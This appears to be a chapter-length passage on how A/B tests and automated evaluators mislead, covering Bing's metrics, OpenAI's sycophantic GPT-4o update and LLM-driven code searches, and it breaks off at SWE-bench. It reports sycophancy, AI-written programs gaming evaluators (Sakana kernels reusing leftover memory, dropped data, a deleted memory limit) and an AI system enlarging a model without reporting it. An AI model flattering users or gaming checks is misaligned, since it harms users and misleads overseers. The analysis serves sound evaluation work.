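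Queries rose because people who did not find what they wanted searched again. People also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more relevant compared with the poor results around them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

They then split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

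A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the experimenter decides how many users are in each group, so the first part cannot measure success. That leaves:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

When search improves, sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back more often, and queries per session should fall because people find their answer in fewer attempts. Total queries can therefore rise either because search got better or because it got worse, as these invented figures for one month show.

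| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Poor results, at first | 9.6 | 2.3 | 22.1 |
| Poor results, once people have started to use other search engines | 8 | 2.3 | 18.4 |

Queries per user are up 10% at first and stay above the old level until sessions per user have fallen by 13%. A team watching only queries per user would therefore notice the problem late.

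Kohavi and colleagues do not report what happened to sessions per user during the bug. They describe another bug that gave users a really bad experience, and three months later those users' behaviour had not fully recovered. A short period of bad service could therefore plausibly do lasting damage.

### Choosing an overall success metric

An experiment's *overall evaluation criterion* is the metric used to judge whether it succeeded. Kohavi and colleagues argue that it should reflect the long-term value of a customer, and Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion. Queries per session would not work alone, because it falls both when people find an answer immediately and when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing it only if users still complete their task, which is hard to observe.

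A practical drawback of sessions per user is that running an experiment for longer hardly makes the estimate more precise. The width of the 95% interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to the ratio of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to the square root of the number of users. More users join as an experiment runs, which usually narrows the interval, but for sessions per user the coefficient of variation also grows and cancels out the benefit. At Bing, the ratio changed by less than 10% over 31 days. To detect a small change, a team therefore needs more users in the experiment each day. Clicks and similar metrics do become more precise with time, which probably makes them tempting substitutes.

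### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, 500 million people a week used OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. It then writes its own responses, which several reward signals rate for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes highly rated responses more likely, so the weight of each signal affects the model's behaviour.

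The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account describes a test that removed one change at a time. The A/B test compared the whole update with the existing model, so it could not identify the cause.

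| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all users |
| 27 April | Late in the evening, it changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | It begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | It publishes its first account |
| 2 May | It publishes its second account |

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions and gave some users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

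OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users.

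Complaints began at once. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

### Why the A/B test favoured flattery

OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between two responses, and usage patterns. So it trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then tested it partly by counting them. A good result showed that the training had worked as intended, but it was weak evidence that OpenAI had trained for the right thing. Choosing the most popular of several candidates made this worse, because if they differed in how much they flattered people, and flattery earns approval, the choice selected for flattery a second time.

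A team using Bing's criterion, sessions per user, would probably have approved HH, because HH raised a similar metric, the share of users who came back each day. Sessions per user is a good metric only if the product's likely faults drive people away, as poor search results tend to. Flattery gives users who enjoy it a reason to return.

The public complaints do not prove that most users disliked HH, because people who complain online are not a random sample of users. The average user may have liked it throughout. That would not make the release right, since people can like responses that are bad for them.

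A study by Myra Cheng of Stanford and her colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, tested this with randomised experiments. In one, described in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming AI. People trusted and preferred the affirming AI, though it made them less inclined to apologise or take responsibility. Willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict fell by up to 28% after a single interaction, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. These are stated intentions, and some people may have been right not to apologise. Even so, the affirming AI would have won an A/B test that measured only preference.

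The test also compared HH only with another version of GPT-4o. OpenAI rolled back to the late-March update, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. If the control group used that version, HH could have passed a test for being no more sycophantic than before and still been too sycophantic.

### The new launch rule and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It said rough measurements or testers' judgement could justify this. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

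This rule would have allowed OpenAI to stop HH, but it does not specify how strong an objection has to be. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to updates that turn out well. If some testers find most new models slightly off, their objection to HH was less informative than it looks in hindsight. The rule also competes with commercial goals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

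The first published measurements showed a large improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations was 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the main model, based on a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users, roughly in line with the main model's 64% fall on the fixed set.

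However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. OpenAI does not say in the card how far the training and test scores share a method, so GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the scoring detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, makes this objection and argues that such training teaches a model to flatter people without their noticing. It accepts that less obvious flattery is still a large improvement in the short term. To find out whether GPT-5 flatters people less or only less obviously, OpenAI would need a measure that it did not use in training.

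Cheng's study offers an outside comparison but does not isolate GPT-5. The Decoder reports that, on average, 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Those readers may sometimes be mistaken, but probably not in half of the cases.

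Tests of sycophancy measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one kind, which counts how often a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one when the user objects. This kind would not detect praise for a soggy cereal cafe, because there is no correct answer for the model to change. Another kind measures how much a model protects the user's self-image, which is closer to what went wrong with HH.

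Scores also depend heavily on wording. In *SWAY* (2026), one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 0.505 when users phrased a firm view as a command and 0.003 when they phrased it as a question. These tests can be confounded too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines the SycEval benchmark, which varies the timing and strength of a user's objection together, so it is hard to tell which one changed the model's answer.

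Removing thumbs-up data from training would probably not remove all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models from different stages of training. Even models that had learned only from text tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. Those models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training showed this behavior. Further training includes imitating example responses as well as learning from preferences, so this result does not show that user feedback caused the behavior.

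OpenAI's newer reports focus on harms related to sycophancy. The contents list of *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report for ChatGPT's default models, has no section on sycophancy, but the report includes long simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance and responses to self-harm. On self-harm, 9.9% of responses from the model GPT-5.6 Sol violated OpenAI's policy, three times the 3.3% for the June version it replaced, and the increase was statistically significant.

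Here, too, a good online result outweighed a warning from another test. OpenAI released the model because it saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. Both results may be right, since the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and do not measure how often such responses occur in ordinary use. But OpenAI does not say how large an increase the online experiments could have detected.

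### The objection that every metric is a proxy

Someone at Bing or OpenAI could reply that no company can measure customers' long-term welfare directly, so it isn't useful to criticise a metric for being only a proxy. Sessions per user and every sycophancy score are proxies, and so is the judgement of expert testers, which depends on the taste of a few people.

Some proxies are much easier than others to raise by making the product worse. Kohavi and colleagues warn against a criterion that a team can improve by doing something "clearly wrong" for the business. An approver can check for this before the experiment by imagining a deliberately bad version of the product and predicting which way the metric would move. A search engine with worse results would get more queries, so queries per user fails the check. A chatbot that praised everyone would probably get more thumbs-up clicks, and perhaps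 more return visits. The check needs no data, but the approver has to think of the right bad version.

It also helps to combine metrics that fail in different ways. For a search engine, more sessions per user together with fewer queries per session is better evidence of improvement than either change alone, because the two are less likely to be misleading in the same case. Combining thumbs-up clicks with side-by-side preferences helps less, since flattery can raise both.

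### Guardrail metrics

A *guardrail metric* is one that must not worsen, however much the main metric improves. Kohavi and colleagues don't use the term, but they describe such a rule for Bing, where changes that raise revenue should not reduce engagement measures like sessions per user. A sycophancy test can serve as a guardrail metric when a chatbot is released.

The rule needs a margin, because no experiment can show that a metric has not worsened at all. Suppose a team will accept a fall in sessions per user of at most 0.5%. The experiment gives an estimated fall of 0.3%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.9% to a rise of 0.3%. A team that only checks for a statistically significant fall would approve the change. But the data are compatible with a fall of 0.9%, so the experiment has not shown that the change stays within the limit. Checking only for significance also makes a harmful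 change more likely to pass when the experiment is small and imprecise.

Serious but rare harms are especially hard to protect against in this way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An experiment with 100,000 users in each group would include about 70 such people per group, and could reliably detect only an increase of about 50% or more. Detecting a 10% increase would take over 2.3 million users in each group, even if OpenAI recognised every case correctly. Simulated conversations can test for such harms with far fewer people, but they do not show how common the harms are in real use.

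Adding more guardrails also creates false alarms. If a team has 20 independent guardrails and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in 64% of harmless experiments. Staff may then get used to explaining alarms away. Requiring stronger evidence before an alarm goes off reduces false alarms but lets more real harm through. A guardrail also covers only a harm that someone has thought to measure, and OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy when it released HH.

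### Long-run holdbacks

A team can also release a change to most users but keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for months. This can reveal effects that develop too slowly for an ordinary experiment to detect, such as people gradually leaving a search engine. The second Bing bug had a persistent effect, which suggests that such effects can last for months.

Running the experiment longer will not usually change what the team concludes from the same metric. Kohavi and colleagues looked for experiments in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a change, and found none. A holdback is therefore most useful for measuring what the team could not observe in the first weeks, such as whether people remain customers.

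Keeping the groups separate for months is difficult. Many websites recognise visitors by cookies, and people who delete theirs may end up in the other group, which makes the two groups more alike. The rest of the product also changes. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If the holdback receives none of them, a six-month comparison measures the combined effect of several updates, but if it receives the later ones, it is no longer on the old version. While the company waits for results, it also withholds any improvements from the holdback and exposes everyone else to any harm.

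For GPT-4o, the choice of outcome would still have been the main problem. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but some people stay satisfied with a flattering model for a long time. Fortune (2026) describes users protesting OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. They are a small and unusual group, since only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o daily. But a holdback that measured satisfaction or return visits would have counted their attachment as success.

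OpenAI could instead ask both groups how they are doing. It had already worked with MIT researchers on a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or unwell people may turn to a chatbot more. OpenAI could estimate an update's effect on people's lives by asking the same questions of users who received it and a random holdback who did not, provided that enough people in both groups replied and that flattery did not also change how they described themselves.

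## AI-written systems code judged on narrow workloads

OpenAI chose HH from a handful of versions its engineers had made, partly because users preferred it. Some systems software teams now automate both steps, using a language model to write candidate programs and another program to score them. They use this method for schedulers, which decide which machine runs each job; load balancers, which spread work across machines; and routines for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The score measures how well a candidate ran on the workloads chosen for the test, and there may be only a few of these.

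### How the search works

A person supplies a working program, a description of the problem, some workloads and a scoring rule. A language model rewrites part of the program. A second program, the *evaluator*, runs the new version on the workloads and scores it. The search stores each version with its score and picks some of the better ones for the model to build on next. This repeats until someone stops the search or the budget runs out.

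The evaluator usually runs a simulator instead of the real system. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, gives two reasons: real systems often have more code than a language model can take in at once, and a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) explains that this makes the score a proxy. A program that does well in a simulator or on a recorded workload may still cost more, or break a requirement, in real use.

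Choosing the fastest of many measured versions also tends to overstate the improvement, an effect called the winner's curse. If the model writes 100 versions that all run as fast as the original, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1%, the best version will appear about 2.5% faster on average. A version that exploits a fault in the evaluator also gets a high score, and the model may then build its next attempts on it.

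### The Berkeley study of ten systems problems

Cheng and colleagues took ten problems from networking, databases and other areas of computer systems. Most of these problems already had a solution published by human researchers. The team tried three open-source search programs (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve), each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro, and ran every combination three times. Each search could make up to 100 attempts, and typically took a few hours and cost less than $30.

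The table shows the main gains over the solutions the study used for comparison. The study often gives more than one figure for the same problem.

| Problem | Gain in the summary table | Gain elsewhere in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs with deadlines on cheap cloud machines that can disappear at any time | 7% on average, up to 16% | 6% on average, up to 35% |
| The same problem across several regions | 26% | 17% |
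| Spreading the parts of an AI model across GPUs | 13 times faster | 13 times, or 5 times in one list |
| Reordering database tables before a language model reads them | 3.9 times faster | 3 times faster |
| Ordering a batch of database transactions known in advance | 60% | 60%, or 34% in one list |
| Copying data to several clouds at low cost | None | None |

Some of the differences come from the choice of baseline. The 26% is relative to a single-region method and the 17% to a multi-region one. Other differences are probably left over from an earlier version of the study, *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reported the five-fold speed-up.

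The choice of baseline can change the size of a gain far more than these discrepancies do. The new program took 1.51 milliseconds to work out how to spread an AI model across GPUs. An unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.5 milliseconds, and the open-source one took 693. The speed-up is therefore 13-fold over the company's program and 459-fold over the open-source one.

On the cloud-copying problem, the searches started from a program that sends a separate copy to every destination. The best solution they found cut the cost by 31% by sending data once to a cheap intermediate location and forwarding it from there. Someone who saw only that figure would have approved a more expensive method than one human researchers had already published. The published method cost 626 on the study's scale, while the best combination of search program and model averaged 690, about 10% more.

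The headline gains also come from the best of six combinations. For jobs with deadlines in one region, the published human policy had a cost of 101.7. One combination averaged 95.7, which is the 6% gain. Another averaged 99.1, and the other four did worse than the human policy, averaging between 105.0 and 112.7. The summary also lists a 7% gain on a tenth problem, improving a team of AI agents that write software, although no combination's three-run average exceeded the baseline. A team that tries the method once would probably get less than the headline gains.

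### Evaluators that rewarded broken programs

Cheng and colleagues argue that systems problems suit this method because solutions are easy to check. They give the example of checking whether a load balancer schedules all its tasks. But several of their own evaluators lacked this kind of check at first.

In the problem of spreading an AI model across GPUs, the model is made of many parts, called experts, and only a few of them process each input. The program has to place copies of the experts so that no GPU has much more work than the others. One version achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of each. On the cloud-copying problem, a version cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. On a third problem, placing several models on shared GPUs, a version deleted the variable that held the GPUs' memory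 limit. This caused an error, but the new code caught it and continued without the limit.

The team of AI agents shows how a proxy can stop tracking the outcome during a search. The evaluator counted failures of coordination and checking, and programs with fewer failures scored higher. The first two rounds of changes raised the share of software tasks that the agents completed from 40% to 47% and then to 53%. In the third round, the search could also change the number and types of agents, and it removed the agent that checked the others' work. Without that agent, there were no checking failures to count, but the completion rate fell to 30%.

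Each of these faults is easy to fix once noticed, and a 90% saving is surprising enough to make people check. A version that dropped 3% of the data for a 3% saving might be accepted as a modest success. *Let the Barbarians In*, a SIGOPS blog version of the study, calls a flawed evaluator the primary cause of flawed solutions.

Cheng and colleagues recommend letting the model edit only the part of the program that it should improve. They give no counts, but in their experience, models that could rewrite the whole file exploited the evaluator more often and in less obvious ways. The restriction would have protected the memory limit, because that variable could have been kept outside the editable part. It would not have prevented the zero weights, because the code that the model was supposed to rewrite could output them.

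### Fitting the program to the test

A program can be correct and still do well only because it fits the workloads chosen to test it. One of the ten problems was congestion control, which decides how fast each sender transmits so that data does not pile up in the network. The simulator launched ten new data flows at about the same time towards a receiver that was already handling one long flow. The best program cut the average queue by 49% with almost the same throughput. Its most effective change was to start each new flow at a tenth of the link's maximum rate instead of the full rate.

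The program starts each flow at a tenth of the maximum rate, so the ten flows in the test exactly fill the link. A tenth may be a sensible starting rate in general, or the search may have fitted it to the test. With 50 flows, the combined starting rate would be five times the link's capacity, and a single flow on an idle link would start at a tenth of the speed it could use. The program adjusts its rates after the start, so it might recover quickly in both cases. An approver would want results for 1, 5, 50 and 100 flows before approving the program for use.

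Cheng and colleagues warn about overfitting in general but give little direct evidence of it. They report that evaluating the deadline scheduler on only one pattern of machine availability made it worse on unseen workloads, but the appendix they cite for this test instead compares searches that used 3% of the training data with searches that used all of it. The appendix gives no figures for the loss in performance and describes the resulting curves as similar, with the methods ranked in the same order.

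Their other test varied how much feedback the model received on each result. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the feedback gave only the total cost, by 13.0% with details of the five worst cases, and by 10.2% with a full breakdown for every recorded workload. They attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting, which is plausible because a model given every detail of the test workloads can write code that fits their peculiarities. But repeated runs on this problem had standard deviations between 0.5 and 5.0 on a cost of about 100, so chance could also explain a gap of 2.8 points.

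To limit overfitting on this problem, they used only 30% of the recorded workloads during the search. They then reported the result for the full set, which appears to include that 30%. This could hide some overfitting. If the gain were 10% on the workloads used in the search and 6% overall, it would be only 4.3% on the rest:

(6% − 0.3 × 10%) ÷ 0.7 = 4.3%

Reporting the remaining 70% separately would remove the doubt at no extra cost.

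The language model may also have seen the answer before the search began. In one version of the transaction problem, the scheduler had to decide the order as requests arrived. OpenEvolve started from a random order and arrived at the best published algorithm. The researchers thought the model had probably read the paper describing it. This doesn't matter if a company only wants a good scheduler, but it makes the result poor evidence that the method would solve the company's own unpublished problem.

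The study recommends varied workloads, a separate validation set, and a penalty for long programs, which discourages code that treats individual test cases specially. It also proposes evaluating programs in stages, first with a rough cost model, then with more detailed simulators, and finally on the real system. This saves money because only the few programs that pass each stage go on to the next, but a good program that the first stage wrongly rejects never reaches the real system.

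### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

A GPU routine, or *kernel*, seems easier to judge than a scheduler, because its output should match that of an existing routine and its speed can be measured directly. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and speed up kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. Sakana AI reported that its system successfully translated over 90% of the operations in PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, and made about 75% of them faster than PyTorch's own versions. It claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

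Other people could not reproduce these speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had bypassed the correctness check. In a statement added on 24 February to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a way to exploit memory in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check in a number of cases.

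A kernel that computes nothing can pass a correctness check because of how memory is reused. The evaluator runs the PyTorch routine to get the right answer, then releases the memory that held it. When the new kernel allocates memory of the same size for its output, it can receive the same block with the right answer still in it. If the kernel then does nothing, its output is still correct and it appears extremely fast. Filling the block with meaningless values before the kernel runs would expose this.

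Outsiders could find the fault because Sakana had published its roughly 30,000 kernels along with the claim. If it had published only the speed-ups, they would have had no code to examine.

### The corrected speed-ups

That September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Sakana, reported results for a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for AI-written kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when the researchers excluded tasks with known flaws. On some of those tasks, kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The result is far more modest than the February figures but does not directly correct them, because they came from an older system and described its best cases.

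A few fake results can change an average this much. If 196 kernels are 1.49 times as fast as PyTorch and four appear to be 100 times as fast, the ordinary average is 3.46. The geometric mean, which Amaral's example also used, is only 1.62. But the geometric mean would have hidden the problem better, because someone who sees a score of 3.46 is more likely to look for the four kernels.

### How a wrong or over-specialised kernel passes

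GPU results are rarely identical to the last digit, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so a correctness test allows a small difference. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another AI system for writing kernels, gives KernelBench's tolerance as 0.01. If all the right answers in a task are within 0.01 of zero, a kernel that always returns zero could pass. Lange and colleagues list such small outputs among KernelBench's flaws, along with tasks whose output hardly changes when the input does.

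The FM Agent's developers reduced the tolerance to 0.0001. This catches more wrong kernels but may also reject correct ones that round differently, particularly if they use low-precision numbers for speed. Choosing test inputs that produce large and varied outputs catches wrong kernels without this drawback.

Some tasks also contain unnecessary work. If a task does a long calculation and then multiplies the result by zero, a kernel can skip the calculation and return zero. The simplification is legitimate, and the answer is right for every ordinary input. But real programs seldom contain such steps, so the speed-up has no value for them.

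KernelBench also tests each kernel on inputs of only one size. For example, a kernel written for a table with 1,024 columns might assign one column to each of 1,024 parallel threads. If the table had 1,000 columns, 24 threads would read memory outside it, and if it had 2,000, the kernel would leave 976 columns unprocessed. Neither fault would appear if every test table had 1,024 columns.

Sakana's stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, varies the starting values and input sizes when it checks correctness. It includes tasks from real AI models and covers the calculations used in both training and ordinary use. On this benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in ordinary use, with smaller gains for the training calculations.

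Lange and colleagues optimised each kernel's speed for one input size, then tested it on others. The kernels for two simple operations lost speed at the new sizes, but those for a block from ResNet, an image-recognition model, kept their advantage. Checking correctness at several sizes is therefore not enough to decide whether a kernel is fast, because it can give right answers at every size and be fast only at the one it was optimised for.

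Specialised code can still be useful. A service that runs one model on inputs of one size benefits fully from a kernel made for that size. Software can also check the input size and use the PyTorch routine for other sizes. The approver then needs to know what share of real calls have the size the kernel was made for, just as the engineer in the first section's invented example needed to know the share of short jobs.

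Lange and colleagues also had language models check kernels for errors before running them. These checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, in tuning sets of 30 kernels each. Checking helps save GPU time, since it raised the share of working kernels among those tested from 55–70% to 80–85%, but the checkers' accuracy is far too low for them to replace the tests.

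A kernel's speed-up over PyTorch also depends on the version of PyTorch. If PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds and the kernel takes 5, the kernel is twice as fast. If a new release of PyTorch takes 6 milliseconds, the same kernel is only 1.2 times as fast. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares newer kernels with Sakana's archive and notes that the two sets of results used different PyTorch versions, CUDA versions and timing methods. The paper first excludes kernels that gamed the test, taking the next-fastest kernel for each problem until one passes inspection.

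### Irrelevant details that change the measured speed

Even with correct code and a representative workload, a speed measurement may depend on details that nobody thinks to report. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether the compiler option O3, which applies more optimisation than O2, makes programs faster. They found that the answer could depend on the order in which a program's files were linked and on the size of the environment variables.

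Link order is the order in which the linker joins separately compiled files into one program. Environment variables are short pieces of text, such as the user's name or the current folder, that the operating system passes to each program when it starts. Neither changes what the program calculates, but both can change where its code or data sits in memory, and processors handle some positions faster than others. For example, two pieces of data that a program uses together may compete for the same place in the processor's fast memory, depending on their addresses.

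Two engineers could therefore run the same comparison on identical machines and disagree about whether O3 helped, because one had a longer user name. Mytkowicz and colleagues found this kind of bias on all three types of processor they tried (one was simulated), with both compilers, and in most programs in a standard benchmark. They also surveyed 133 recent research papers and found that none of those with experimental results dealt with the problem adequately.

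Repeating a measurement in the same set-up averages out random variation between runs, but not the effect of the set-up itself. In an invented example, a change makes a program 1% faster on average. The measured gain has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across set-ups and 0.5 points between runs in the same set-up.

| Method | Typical 95% interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 measurements in one set-up | Measured gain ± 0.1 points | The gain in that set-up, which could easily be anywhere from −5% to 7% |
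| One measurement in each of 100 random set-ups | Measured gain ± 0.6 points | The average gain over such set-ups, 1% |

The first method gives a very precise answer that may even have the wrong sign. The second, which Mytkowicz and colleagues propose, is to vary the link order and environment size at random, measure the old and new programs in many set-ups, and report the average with its uncertainty. The resulting interval is wider, but it better reflects how much the engineer knows.

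Randomisation accounts only for the details that experimenters vary. If every measurement comes from one machine, the result may not hold on others. The average gain may also differ from the gain in the copy of the program that a company installs. But the next update will probably rearrange the program in memory, so the average is usually the better estimate of the lasting benefit.

Set-up effects of a few per cent cannot explain a 13-fold speed-up, but they could explain many of the small improvements that accumulate during an automated search. The FM Agent's developers increased the number of timed runs from 10 to 128 and the number of warm-up runs from 1 to 32. The extra runs reduce random variation and the effect of a slow start, but they do not remove a bias that is the same in every run.

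### A search-ranking model tested in a bundle

A live test would settle many of these questions if it tested the new code alone. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes an AI system that improves the model that ranks search results at Trip.com, an online travel company. Language models propose a change, write the code, train the new ranking model and decide whether to keep the change. A human scientist sets the direction and resolves disagreements.

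The score was the average of six AUROCs, the measure that hospitals use for prediction models, for predictions of clicks and bookings over seven days of new data. A change designed by people had raised it by 0.00118, and the AI system's changes added 0.00083. In the past, offline gains of about 0.001 had come with a rise of about 0.1% in the share of visitors who booked. Wu and Hsieh point out that the combined gain of 0.00201 is above 0.001. But the human-designed change was above 0.001 by itself, so the combined gain is little evidence for the value of the AI system's changes, which added less than that.

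They also trained each version only once. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores, so without repeats nobody knows how much of the 0.00083 is chance. They acknowledge this and dismiss one step of 0.00002 as too small to interpret. They also appear to have used the same seven days of data to choose versions and to report the final gain, which would favour versions that scored well by chance.

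The company put the new model through its normal release process, where the live A/B test combined it with many other changes, much as OpenAI had tested several changes to GPT-4o together. Wu and Hsieh therefore make no claim about the new model's effect on real users. They describe bundling as an industry reality. A bundled test protects the company against a bundle that is harmful overall, but the company can't learn from it which parts to keep. That would require assigning the changes to users separately.

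The company then relies on the offline score to decide which ideas get credit, but the AI system sometimes raised that score through mistakes. In some cases it made the model larger without reporting it. Larger models often predict better, so the new version won even though the idea under test might have contributed nothing. People found such errors by reading the code and the system's notes on each version. Automatically comparing parameter counts before and after every change would catch unreported increases in model size.

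Size also matters because the score leaves out the cost of running the model. One deliberate change joined five sequences of 40 items, describing a user's past behaviour, into a single sequence of 200. The main calculation grows with the square of the length, so the cost of that step rose fivefold:

200² ÷ (5 × 40²) = 40,000 ÷ 8,000 = 5

Wu and Hsieh state that a gain counts only if the model still responds quickly enough, but they do not report the response times.

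### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule at Google

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the same kind of search, and one of its results has been checked more fully. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes this result, a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory while much of its processing power is free, or the reverse, no new job fits and the leftover capacity is *stranded*.

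The rule gives every possible machine a score and prefers the highest. If *c* is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory, the score is:

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal. Suppose a job needs half of the free processing power and half of the free memory on one machine. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine it needs 20% of the free processing power and 80% of the free memory, so the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score, so the second isn't left with plenty of processing power but almost no memory. Engineers can work through such a short formula by hand, which is much harder with the Berkeley programs, which averaged between 262 and 458 lines depending on the search program.

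During the search, a simulator scored candidate rules on past records of jobs and machines across Google's data centres. The team then tested the chosen rule on more recent records that the search had not used, where it outperformed the existing rule. Google introduced it across all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, and that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

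The test on newer records checked for overfitting more directly than the Berkeley study did for its deadline scheduler. The records also came from the company's own machines, so the test workload probably differed little from the real one. Measurement after deployment could reveal what the simulator had left out.

But Novikov and colleagues do not report the simulator's predicted saving, the uncertainty of the measured 0.7%, or what they compared to get that figure. If Google kept some groups of machines on the old rule, the comparison could be strong. If it compared stranded capacity before and after the change, new machines or a different mix of jobs could easily have shifted the figure by a few tenths of a per cent. Google has good reason to measure this carefully, since 0.7% of its computing capacity is worth a great deal, but outsiders cannot check the figure.

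## Coding and reasoning benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3

Google could test AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on records from its own machines. A company that wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its code often starts with public benchmark scores instead. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, for example to read files, edit code and run programs. One of the most widely used benchmarks for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers have already fixed in real software.

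### How a past bug fix becomes a test

SWE-bench's problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task pairs a report with the code change that resolved it. That change contains both the repair and new tests.

The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the repair. It then writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. Scoring software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and passed after the original repair, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second group passed both before and after, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and a task counts as solved only if the patch passes all of them.

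The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, and in August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review.

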